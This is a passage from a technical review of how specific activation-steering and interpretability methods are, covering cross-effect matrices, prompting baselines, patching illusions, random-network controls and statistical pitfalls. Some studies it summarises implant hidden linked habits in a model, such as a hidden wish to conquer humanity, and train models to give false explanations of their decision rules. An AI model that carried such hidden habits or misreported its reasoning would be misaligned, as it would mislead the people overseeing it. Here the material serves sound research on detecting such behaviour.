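Researchers often support a claim of specificity by testing a few control behaviours that they chose themselves. Finding no change in those behaviours is weak evidence. If a sentiment direction disturbs 22 of 66 other behaviours, three controls picked at random would all be undisturbed about 29% of the time, and someone who knows which behaviours rarely change could pick three undisturbed controls every time. Researchers can also do this unintentionally, because they tend to test the behaviours that they designed their method to preserve. Goyal and Daumé's directions for following a passage looked fairly harmless until the tests included a situation not covered by the training examples.

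### From a list to a matrix

A cross-effect matrix removes much of this choice. The researcher fixes a list of behaviours in advance, steers each one in turn and measures all of them every time. Each row is a steered behaviour, each column is a measured one, and each entry is the slope of the measured behaviour's score against steering strength. RAVEL's tests of city attributes have a similar layout, but they replace facts instead of steering behaviours.

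In this invented example, a researcher steers a model's reviews at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and scores them from 1 to 4. As the sentiment direction goes up, the sentiment scores are 1.6, 2.1, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.4. The scores for emotional tone, meaning how heated the writing is, are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.6. Because the strengths average zero, the slope is the sum of each strength times its score, divided by the sum of the squared strengths:

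sentiment: 4.4/10 = 0.44

emotional tone: 1.5/10 = 0.15.

These are the first two entries of the matrix.

| Steered behaviour | Sentiment | Emotional tone | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +0.44 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Emotional tone | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Detail | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.50 |

The diagonal gives the efficacy of each direction, and the rest of each row gives that direction's side effects. The sentiment direction adds 0.15/0.44, or about a third of a point of heat, for every point of sentiment. Turning up the heat makes reviews less favourable, perhaps because heated reviews are mostly complaints. Because these two side effects have opposite signs, no single number for how closely sentiment and tone are related could represent both.

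Slopes can miss general damage to the text. If grammar scores 3.0, 3.6, 3.8, 3.6 and 3.0 at the five steering strengths, the slope is zero, even though strong steering in either direction makes the grammar worse. A matrix of slopes therefore needs a separate limit on how far steering may degrade the text.

### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured matrices of this kind for three language models. Their 67 behaviours include empathy, humour, using analogies, making the smallest possible fix to code, and strictness in refusing risky requests. They built a direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. The matrices have rows only for the directions that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for,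 but columns for all 67 behaviours.

The team steered each direction at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four responses at each strength. They limited the strength so that the text stayed coherent and its perplexity rose by no more than 20%. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, then scored every response on every behaviour, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

Each Gemma model's matrix had 3,432 entries off the diagonal, so an ordinary 5% significance test would flag about 172 of them by chance even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged entries to 5%. They also rebuilt each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, and the two versions ranked the entries similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. In a small further check, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007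 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

| Model | Working directions | Entries with a side effect | Side effects per direction | Median size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52 | 33% | 22 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 49% | 32 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47 | 50% | 33 | 0.25 |

Effect sizes are changes in score over the full range of steering strengths. Most are modest on a scale that spans three points, but some are larger. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, a direction for explaining policies raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. The experiment could typically detect only effects of 0.10 points or more, so the true shares may be higher. The number of other behaviours affected also varied widely between directions. In Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

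These counts overstate the number of independent side effects. Many directions make answers either fuller, with more examples and suggestions, or terser, and this single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. A direction that makes answers fuller will register as a change in initiative, in the use of examples and in several other columns. But about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after the team removed this pattern.

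The measured behaviour alone accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the steered behaviour accounted for only 5% to 15%. Some behaviours change under almost any steering, and others hardly change at all. A researcher who tests only the behaviours that hardly change could make almost any direction look specific.

The scoring is the weakest part of the study. A second judge from another family of models agreed closely with the first, but a human rater, one of the authors, met the study's standard for agreement on only four of 15 behaviours. The side effects are real changes in the text, but some columns may not measure exactly the behaviours they are named after.

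### Forecasting an entry before steering

Measuring a full matrix took about 128,000 responses per model, so a way to predict side effects with less computation would be useful. Researchers often compare steering directions, assuming that similar directions have similar effects. In these matrices, the similarity of directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot explain why steering behaviour A sometimes has the opposite effect on behaviour B to the one that steering B has on A. This happened in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough.

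Ong and colleagues therefore treat the steered and the measured behaviour differently. They represent the steered behaviour by its direction v and the measured one by a probe r, which predicts the behaviour's score from a later layer. A matrix W, which they fit on ordinary text, estimates how a change in the earlier layer carries over to the later one. The forecast for the effect of behaviour i on behaviour j is

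(W vᵢ) · rⱼ.

Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, the sentiment direction is (1, 0) and the tone direction is (0, 1). These directions are at right angles, so their similarity is zero, which suggests no side effects. But if the tone probe is (0.3, 1) and the sentiment probe is (1, −0.2), the forecast is that adding the sentiment direction raises tone by 0.3 and adding the tone direction lowers sentiment by 0.2.

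For behaviours left out of the fitting, the correlation between the forecast and actual rankings of side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain similarity. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect method to about 0.8 or 0.9. Among the tenth of entries with the largest forecasts, the predicted sign was right 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. However, when the two methods were compared on the same entries, the forecasts were only 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate on sign than plain similarity, a difference that could be due to chance.

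The method was worse at predicting which effects would be largest. A behaviour's average response to all the other directions predicted this better, but calculating that average requires already having a matrix. So the forecast is more useful for deciding what to test than for replacing the test.

### Prompting as a baseline

Asking the model for the behaviour in a prompt is a useful baseline for specificity, as it was with Durmus and colleagues' prompts about abortion, because it can show that some of a component's side effects are avoidable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts for the models to express. It plotted efficacy against the average loss on eleven measures, covering fluency, relevance, instruction following, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, jailbreaks, refusals,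 truthfulness and two kinds of social bias.

Some activation methods reached a level of efficacy that the main prompting method could not, but they all had a larger average side effect. One was A-PSR, which adds learned directions at every layer and adjusts their strength from token to token. The table shows results for the smaller model on English instructions and includes two of the eleven side-effect measures. All three scores run from 0 to 2.

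| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that a language model wrote for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The comparison with prompting depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. For each point of efficacy, the tailored prompt lost 0.12 points of relevance, A-PSR lost 0.37, and the fixed template lost 0.40. A study that used only the template as its baseline could have concluded that A-PSR was slightly more specific than prompting by this measure.

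Like RAVEL's Iso score, an average of eleven measures can hide a serious loss in one of them. Improvements count as negative losses, so they can also cancel out damage on other measures. The individual scores are more informative than the average for a claim about specificity.

Some weak interventions improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the direction removed these gains or turned them into losses. Yang and colleagues suggest that the concepts are entangled, since a general disturbance should have much the same effect in both directions. But a chance gain would usually disappear on reversal too, so the argument is convincing only for gains that recur. Either way, an improvement is still a side effect, because a direction that makes reviews more favourable and also makes the model better at mathematics does not control sentiment alone.

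The language of the prompts also affects the results. When the team repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the loss of relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods and the loss of fluency for nine, while efficacy usually changed little. A survey in one language can therefore miss side effects even if it covers many behaviours.

### Different methods aimed at one behaviour

A survey can also vary the method while keeping the target the same. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models with 18 datasets. They divide a method's effectiveness by its entanglement:

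effectiveness = average of (new score − old score) / (1 − old score) on the target datasets

entanglement = √[average of (new score − old score)² on all the other datasets].

For example, if steering raises a score for avoiding hallucination from 0.60 to 0.70, its effectiveness is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. If four other scores change by 0.02, −0.02, 0.10 and 0, the entanglement is 0.052 and the ratio is 4.8. Squaring the changes prevents gains from cancelling losses and gives large changes more weight.

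These are the ratios for hallucination and social bias. CAA adds a mean-difference direction. DIM removes one, and ACE removes one but restores a typical value. PCA and LAT add directions found by principal component analysis, PCA at one layer and LAT at several.

| Method | Hallucination: Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Bias: Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
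| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |

No method is best in every case. The high ratios for bias are less impressive than they look, because none of these interventions closed as much as 20% of the gap to a perfect score. A small effect gets a high ratio if its side effects are even smaller. The formula also favours targets that start with high scores, as the bias tests did. Raising a score by 0.05 gives an effectiveness of 0.10 if it starts at 0.5, but 0.50 if it starts at 0.9. Negative ratios are even harder to compare, because when steering makes the target worse, more side effects bring the ratio closer to zero.

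PCA and CAA both made Llama much better at avoiding extrinsic hallucinations, which are claims that neither the prompt nor the training data supports. But PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text in the prompt, while CAA made them more common. The model and the target were the same, so the difference must come from the methods. It may come from where they were applied rather than from the directions themselves, because PCA was applied at every token and CAA only after the instruction.

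Steering the same behaviour can also have different side effects in different models. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's answers to political questions to the left and Llama's to the right. In Qwen, reducing bias on multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes sometimes increased bias when the model was asked to agree or disagree with toxic statements about particular groups.

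Steering only on prompts that resemble the target cases often reduced entanglement without losing much effectiveness. As with Ke and colleagues' classifier for tool use, the benefit came from choosing when to steer, not from a more specific direction. The approach worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts were so similar to ordinary ones that the system steered when it should not have.

### Looking for features with fewer side effects

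Some researchers measure side effects with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so they don't have to name each behaviour. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), Chalnev, Siu and Conmy had Gemma 2 2B write text with and without steering, passed both sets of text through an SAE and compared the average activity of the SAE's 16,384 features. One feature responded to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write years, which usually come next.

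The team measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear rule, y = xM + b, that predicts the changes in features, y, from a vector x. To target feature j, they take the column Mⱼ, the direction that raises j most according to the rule, and subtract a direction for the changes that steering tends to cause whatever its target:

s = Mⱼ/|Mⱼ| − Mb/|Mb|.

In one study, researchers scored steered text for how well it expressed a topic and how coherent it was, then multiplied the two scores. Their vectors did best on seven of nine topics. For London, their vectors scored 0.58, compared with 0.01 for each of the two older methods. For praise, the topic closest to review sentiment, they scored 0.275, about the same as the 0.279 from adding the SAE feature. Loss of coherence was the only side effect the score measured, so the results do not show whether the vectors left other abilities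 intact.

Another approach is to predict which features will steer consistently and with few side effects, and use only those. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) studied 300 features in each of four models. It defined stability as the average similarity between a feature's effect on the output in each context and its average effect, ignoring sign. It defined collateral as the number of later features that changed noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output. It predicted both from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how crowded a feature's direction is by similar directions and how directly the feature affects the next token.

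The table compares features that the predictions ranked as clean with those ranked as messy, using new text. Higher stability and lower collateral are better. An asterisk marks a significant difference between the two groups.

| Model | Stability: clean | Stability: messy | Collateral: clean | Collateral: messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610* | 0.538 | 3.49* | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879* | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
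| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43* | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21* | 0.28 |

Screening helped in every model, but it improved both measures only in GPT-2 small, and the gain in Gemma was tiny. The best single predictor was crowding in GPT-2 small but the size of the feature's direct effect on the next token in Llama, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another. Not every change in a later feature is a side effect, since a sentiment feature, for example, has to change some later features to change the text.

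The low stability in the two larger models fits a finding by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed one SAE feature at a time from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. If removing a feature always raised and lowered the same tokens in the same proportions, its effects would lie along a single direction.

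Among features selected for changing a city's country, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had effects along one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36% of these features, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied in a few dimensions. Another 239 features were active in nearly every example of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing these features together harmed the tasks far more than removing equally active features did, yet only three of the 239 had a single direction of effect. Copying "apple" and copying "car" require different tokens, so a feature that helps with copying need not promote the same token each time.

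The study covers only one layer of one model. A feature with inconsistent effects on tokens can still have a consistent effect on behaviour. A sentiment feature might promote "comfortable" in a review of trousers and "gripping" in a review of a novel. The promoted words would differ, but both reviews would become more favourable. Cross-effect matrices can hide inconsistent effects on behaviour, because each entry is an average over prompts. A direction that makes half of the reviews more heated and the other half calmer could have an entry of zero for emotional tone.

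### Whether the link lies in the model

Surveys can show how common entanglement is among the behaviours, prompts and steering strengths they cover, but they cannot by themselves show what causes it. The model may have learned to link two behaviours, the component may mix two things that the model can otherwise separate, or the method that found the component may have picked up an accidental difference between its example prompts. All three would produce the same kind of entry in a matrix. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may explain their results, but acknowledge that they have not tested this.

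In one experiment, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (*Behavioral Couplings*, 2026) linked pairs of behaviours in a model themselves, so they knew the links were there. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B (trained it further) on documents about invented characters with two habits each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After this training, the model still showed no sign of discouraging friendships. The team then used prompts or steering to bring out only the first habit of each character and measured how often the second appeared.

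| Habit brought out on purpose | Linked habit | Prompting | Steering | Steering, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56% | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 45% | 70% | 60% |

The steering figures are the highest from many combinations of layer and strength, and the linked habits appeared in only some of those combinations. But neither prompting nor steering produced these habits in a model that had not been trained on the documents, so the training must have created the link.

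For the last column, Hahm and colleagues found a direction for the linked habit and removed any overlap with it from the steering direction, but the linked habit still appeared about as often. So making two directions independent at one layer does not guarantee that the behaviours are independent, because later layers can reconnect them.

The results also support comparing steering with prompting, since both revealed a link known to be in the model. But a survey can find a link like Ducky's only if it covers both habits, and few people testing a playful style of explanation would think to ask about friendship.

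## How far the tests themselves can be trusted

Hahm and colleagues could check their steering results because they had built the linked behaviours into the network themselves. Researchers studying an ordinary network have no known answer to check against, so they need to know how often a test indicates specific control in a network that lacks it, and how often it misses real control or side effects.

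### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can produce the predicted change in output by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. The predicted change is therefore not enough to show that the network normally uses that direction.

Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 0) on favourable reviews and (−1, 0) on unfavourable ones. The first neuron tracks sentiment, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every review, but the network would write praise if that neuron's value rose to 1. The network uses information about sentiment carried by other neurons. A researcher now patches an unfavourable review with values from a favourable one.

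| Patched component | Values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Direction (1/√2, 1/√2) | (0, 1) | Praise |

The favourable review has the value 1/√2 along the direction in the last row, and the unfavourable one has −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patch therefore adds √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (1, 1) to (−1, 0). The direction gets its sensitivity to sentiment from the first neuron and its influence on the output from the second. DAS selects for any direction that changes the output, so it can easily find one like this. The direction could even pass a test of side effects if the second neuron influences only sentiment.

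Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. The model completed sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name came first. One search covered the neurons of layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. Another covered the residual stream after layer 8, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

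| Patched component | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The "unread part" of the direction has no effect on what comes next. For the residual stream, this means it has no effect on the three attention heads that matter most for this task. In the neurons of layer 8, removing that part eliminated most of the effect, and patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches worked.

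A search among neurons can easily go wrong. Layer 8 has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions being searched have no effect on the output. The team's tests on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns did not expose the problem, so ordinary held-out data is not enough to detect it.

The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues found that fact edits work in layers where tracing finds little. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with changes along single directions. When they removed the unread part of these directions, the edits' success score fell below 0.001, where 1 is perfect.

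### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the results Makelov et al. call illusions reflect how networks actually spread information over many neurons, and that removing the unread part is a faulty check.

Their main example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used. For an input x, its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third neuron therefore seems to carry x to the output. But part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), doesn't affect the output. Removing that part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5. Patching the third neuron gives an output of 5, while patching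 with only the remaining part gives 1.8, so by this check the third neuron's direction loses 80% of its effect.

That figure depends on the direction's length. Patching along a direction normally requires a length of 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it restores the full effect: the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues state instead that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The misleading direction, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), also gives 5 after the same treatment. So in this network the check doesn't rule out the genuine direction, but it doesn't distinguish it from the misleading one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of a layer with the residual stream.

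The teams also disagree about whether the direction in layer 8 did anything worth explaining. It made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch can halve a preference without changing any answer, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share such a task, so one that accounts for nearly half of the preference matters. The intact model typically favoured the right name by 33 to 1. Cutting that name's score advantage by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1, a large change even though the model still favours the right name.

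Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the experiments on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may only have found a direction that produces one answer.

Both teams agree that the residual stream carries the order of the names, and Wu and colleagues' own DAS direction there changed the answer in about 70% of cases. They disagree about whether a direction that works mainly through its unread part represents anything. The neurons of layer 8 may carry two opposite signals about name order that normally cancel out, and the patch may disturb only one of them. But Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. Random weights can't contain a learned pathway for name order, so a successful patch doesn't prove that one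 exists. Patching the whole component as well is an easy safeguard.

### Values outside the normal range

In the two-neuron example, the patch produces (0, 1), a pair of values that no real review produces. Training never shaped the network's response to such values, so their effects may be poor evidence of how the network behaves in normal use.

Setting a component to values outside its normal range can make it look more or less specific than it is. Suppose a sentiment feature s stays between 0 and 4 on real text, and a later neuron computes max(0, s − 5). The neuron is always off on real text, but it outputs 3 if a researcher steers s to 8. If the neuron influences grammar, the researcher will see a side effect that never occurs in normal use. If it influences sentiment, the feature will appear to have a kind of control over sentiment that it never has in normal use.

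Mueller and colleagues base their benchmark's interventions on patching, partly because it gives a component only values that it takes on some input. This helps, but the patched value and the values of other components can still form a combination that the network never produces on its own. For example, if two neurons always have equal values, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), patching one of them with its value from the opposite case can produce (1, −1).

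A researcher can record the component's values on ordinary text and include at least one steering strength that keeps them within their usual range. Pushing a matched control equally far outside its own range helps to show how much of an effect comes simply from giving the network unusual values. These checks matter for the claim that the network itself uses the component to control the behaviour, but they matter little to someone who only wants a tool for changing the output at a particular strength.

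### Networks with nothing to find

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a test on which it scores well cannot be measuring what training produced. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to identify the tokens that activated each feature. Its scores on this task were similar for trained and random networks in many settings, especially in the larger models.

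The scores did reflect something real, because they fell to about chance when the team replaced every token with fresh random noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. A random network still preserves information about which word it received, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and the description "the word 'great'" may be accurate. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random ones they stayed tied to one or a few. An accurate description of a praise-word feature is therefore poor evidence that training produced it, but a feature that passes the tests with negation and sarcasm would be much harder to explain by word identity alone.

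*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

The paper recommends running the same analysis on B randomised networks and calculating

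p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If seven of 100 random networks match the real one, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to predict the sentiment of IMDB reviews from each layer of BERT and of 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The words of a review reveal much of its sentiment, and a random network preserves them, so training may have had little left to add on this task. BERT's advantage over the random copies also grew in the later layers.

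Random networks are a poor baseline for steering, because an untrained model produces gibberish, which has no sentiment to change. Randomising only the component, or the search for it, works better. Korznikov and colleagues did this with RAVEL, a test that replaces one fact about a city and checks whether the others stay the same. Fully trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and SAEs with partly random directions did as well or better, reaching 0.78.

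That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. SAEs whose directions stayed fixed scored only 0.57 to 0.62, and a component that does nothing scores about 0.5. Choosing among 73,728 random directions therefore produces some apparent specificity, but clearly less than a trained SAE does.

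### Networks with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth found 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common, so a search for the feature behind a rare behaviour could fail even if the network has one.

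Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to perform a task with chosen parts. During training, they patched each chosen part and rewarded the network for changing its output as the intended algorithm would. Networks trained only this way could respond perfectly to those patches even though other parts also influenced the output. So a component can pass every test of this kind and still not be the only one responsible. The team therefore also patched the remaining parts and penalised any change in the output.

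These networks can show which kinds of ablation are reliable. Mean ablation affected the output only when applied to the chosen parts, but zero ablation also implicated parts that should have had no role. Either zero ablation is misleading here, or the network needs a constant contribution from those parts, which training could have left in place because it penalised only changes between one input and another.

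Tests on these networks also revealed a difference between methods that had looked equally good. ACDC, which finds a circuit by intervening on connections, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Part of ACDC's advantage may come from how Gupta and colleagues built the networks, because subnetwork probing relies on gradients and the training left them very small. Each network performs only one task, so these tests can't show whether a method would correctly separate two related behaviours.

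In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained 720 versions of it to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a hidden rule to ten facts about the car. Another AI system saw ten of a version's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability method, and had to predict that version's other decisions.

When the team had trained a model to explain its rule honestly, asking it to do so worked at least as well as any internal method. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were present and their values, not which facts mattered for the decision. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage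 because they came from the original model, not the versions with hidden rules.

According to Barez and colleagues, the field had no widely accepted standard for such tests as of November 2026, and it is an open question whether explanations of a network have an objective ground truth. A closer test of specific control would need a network trained to use one known component for sentiment and another for emotional tone, with a known amount of overlap between them.

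### Why "no significant drop" does not mean no damage

A claim of specificity depends on control behaviours staying the same, and small tests often miss real losses. Suppose a model answers about half of 500 questions correctly. If a researcher tests it on one set of 500 before steering and an independent set afterwards, the 95% interval for the difference is

±1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500) = ±0.062,

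or about 6 percentage points either way. A real loss of 3 points would then fail to reach significance about five times in six. Goyal and Daumé's tests were this size.

Asking the same questions before and after steering improves the test, because most answers stay right or stay wrong and contribute no noise. Let b be the number of answers that change from right to wrong, c the number that change from wrong to right, and n the number of questions. The estimated change is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

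√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

Suppose 30 of 500 answers change from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval of −3.9 to +1.9. The interval contains zero, so the drop is not statistically significant, but a loss of nearly 4 points is also consistent with the data.

To claim that an ability survived, the researcher should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, say 3 points. This is the equivalence margin. The claim succeeds only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. Here are the intervals for the same 1-point drop under four designs:

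| Questions | Scoring | 95% interval, in points | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Independent | −7.2 to +5.2 | No |
| 500 | Paired | −3.9 to +1.9 | No |
| 2,000 | Independent | −4.1 to +2.1 | No |
| 2,000 | Paired | −2.5 to +0.5 | Yes |

None of the four drops is statistically significant, but only the last design supports the claim that accuracy changed by less than 3 points. Many equivalence tests use a 90% interval, which makes them slightly easier to pass. Pairing helps less if steering changes many answers in both directions. It also helps less if the model samples its answers at random, but averaging several answers to each question reduces that problem.

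The margin for side effects should be small compared with the effect on the target. A side effect of 3 points is minor if the target changes by 30 points but not if it changes by 5. A comparison with a matched control needs its own confidence interval, because the two side effects may be about the same size even if only the control's is statistically significant.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

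Researchers usually try many layers, strengths and components, then report the best. If they use the same questions to choose the setting and to measure its effect, the result will be too good on average, because the winner probably benefited from luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected exaggeration for K candidates with independent errors:

(1 − h²) σ κ.

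Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For K = 100, κ is about 2.5.

Suppose a researcher tests a useless direction at 20 layers and five strengths. If the random error in each measured effect has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the best of the 100 settings will appear to improve the target by about 5.5 points. If real differences between settings accounted for half the variance in the measured effects, the standard deviation of those effects would be about 3.1 points, and the best setting would still look about 4 points better than it is. Similarly, choosing the setting that seems to do the least damage makes the damage look smaller than it is. A search for the best ratio of efficacy to side effects can therefore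 exaggerate specificity by both overstating efficacy and understating side effects.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, found that the bias is largest when samples are small, measurements are noisy and candidates are nearly tied. The sentiment neuron and the single units that rivalled it could be nearly tied. When one candidate is far ahead, the bias is small and correcting for it usually isn't worthwhile.

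The simplest remedy is to choose on one part of the data and measure on another. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for rankings of language models by splitting each benchmark's tasks into two random halves. Choosing on half the data is less reliable, but the second half gives an unbiased score for the winner, as long as researchers don't keep reusing it. Mueller and colleagues therefore keep one of their test sets private. For the task with two names, that set contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data.

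Besides using new text, Duan took his rule for predicting which features steer cleanly and applied it to features he had not used to fit it. He also compared the chosen features with random ones of similar expected strength, so that the "clean" features could not score better just because they were weak.

Testing thousands of features also produces chance discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that keep their correlations with one another but have no link of their own to the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it outscores its copy by a large enough margin. The study reported 129 discoveries, with the expected share of false ones limited to 10%. This method controls errors about which features are relevant to a task, but changing a relevant feature may still have no specific effect.

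A finding may be an accident of one training run, and testing the same network on new questions does not rule that out. Repeating the search for a component from different random starting points shows whether the search keeps finding the same one. Retraining the network from other random seeds shows whether the finding extends beyond a single model. A claim about the 2017 review model can be tested on that model alone. Testing whether such models generally develop a neuron that controls sentiment requires several retrained copies, with a new search and a new test in each, because even ten thousand test reviews provide evidence about only one trained network.
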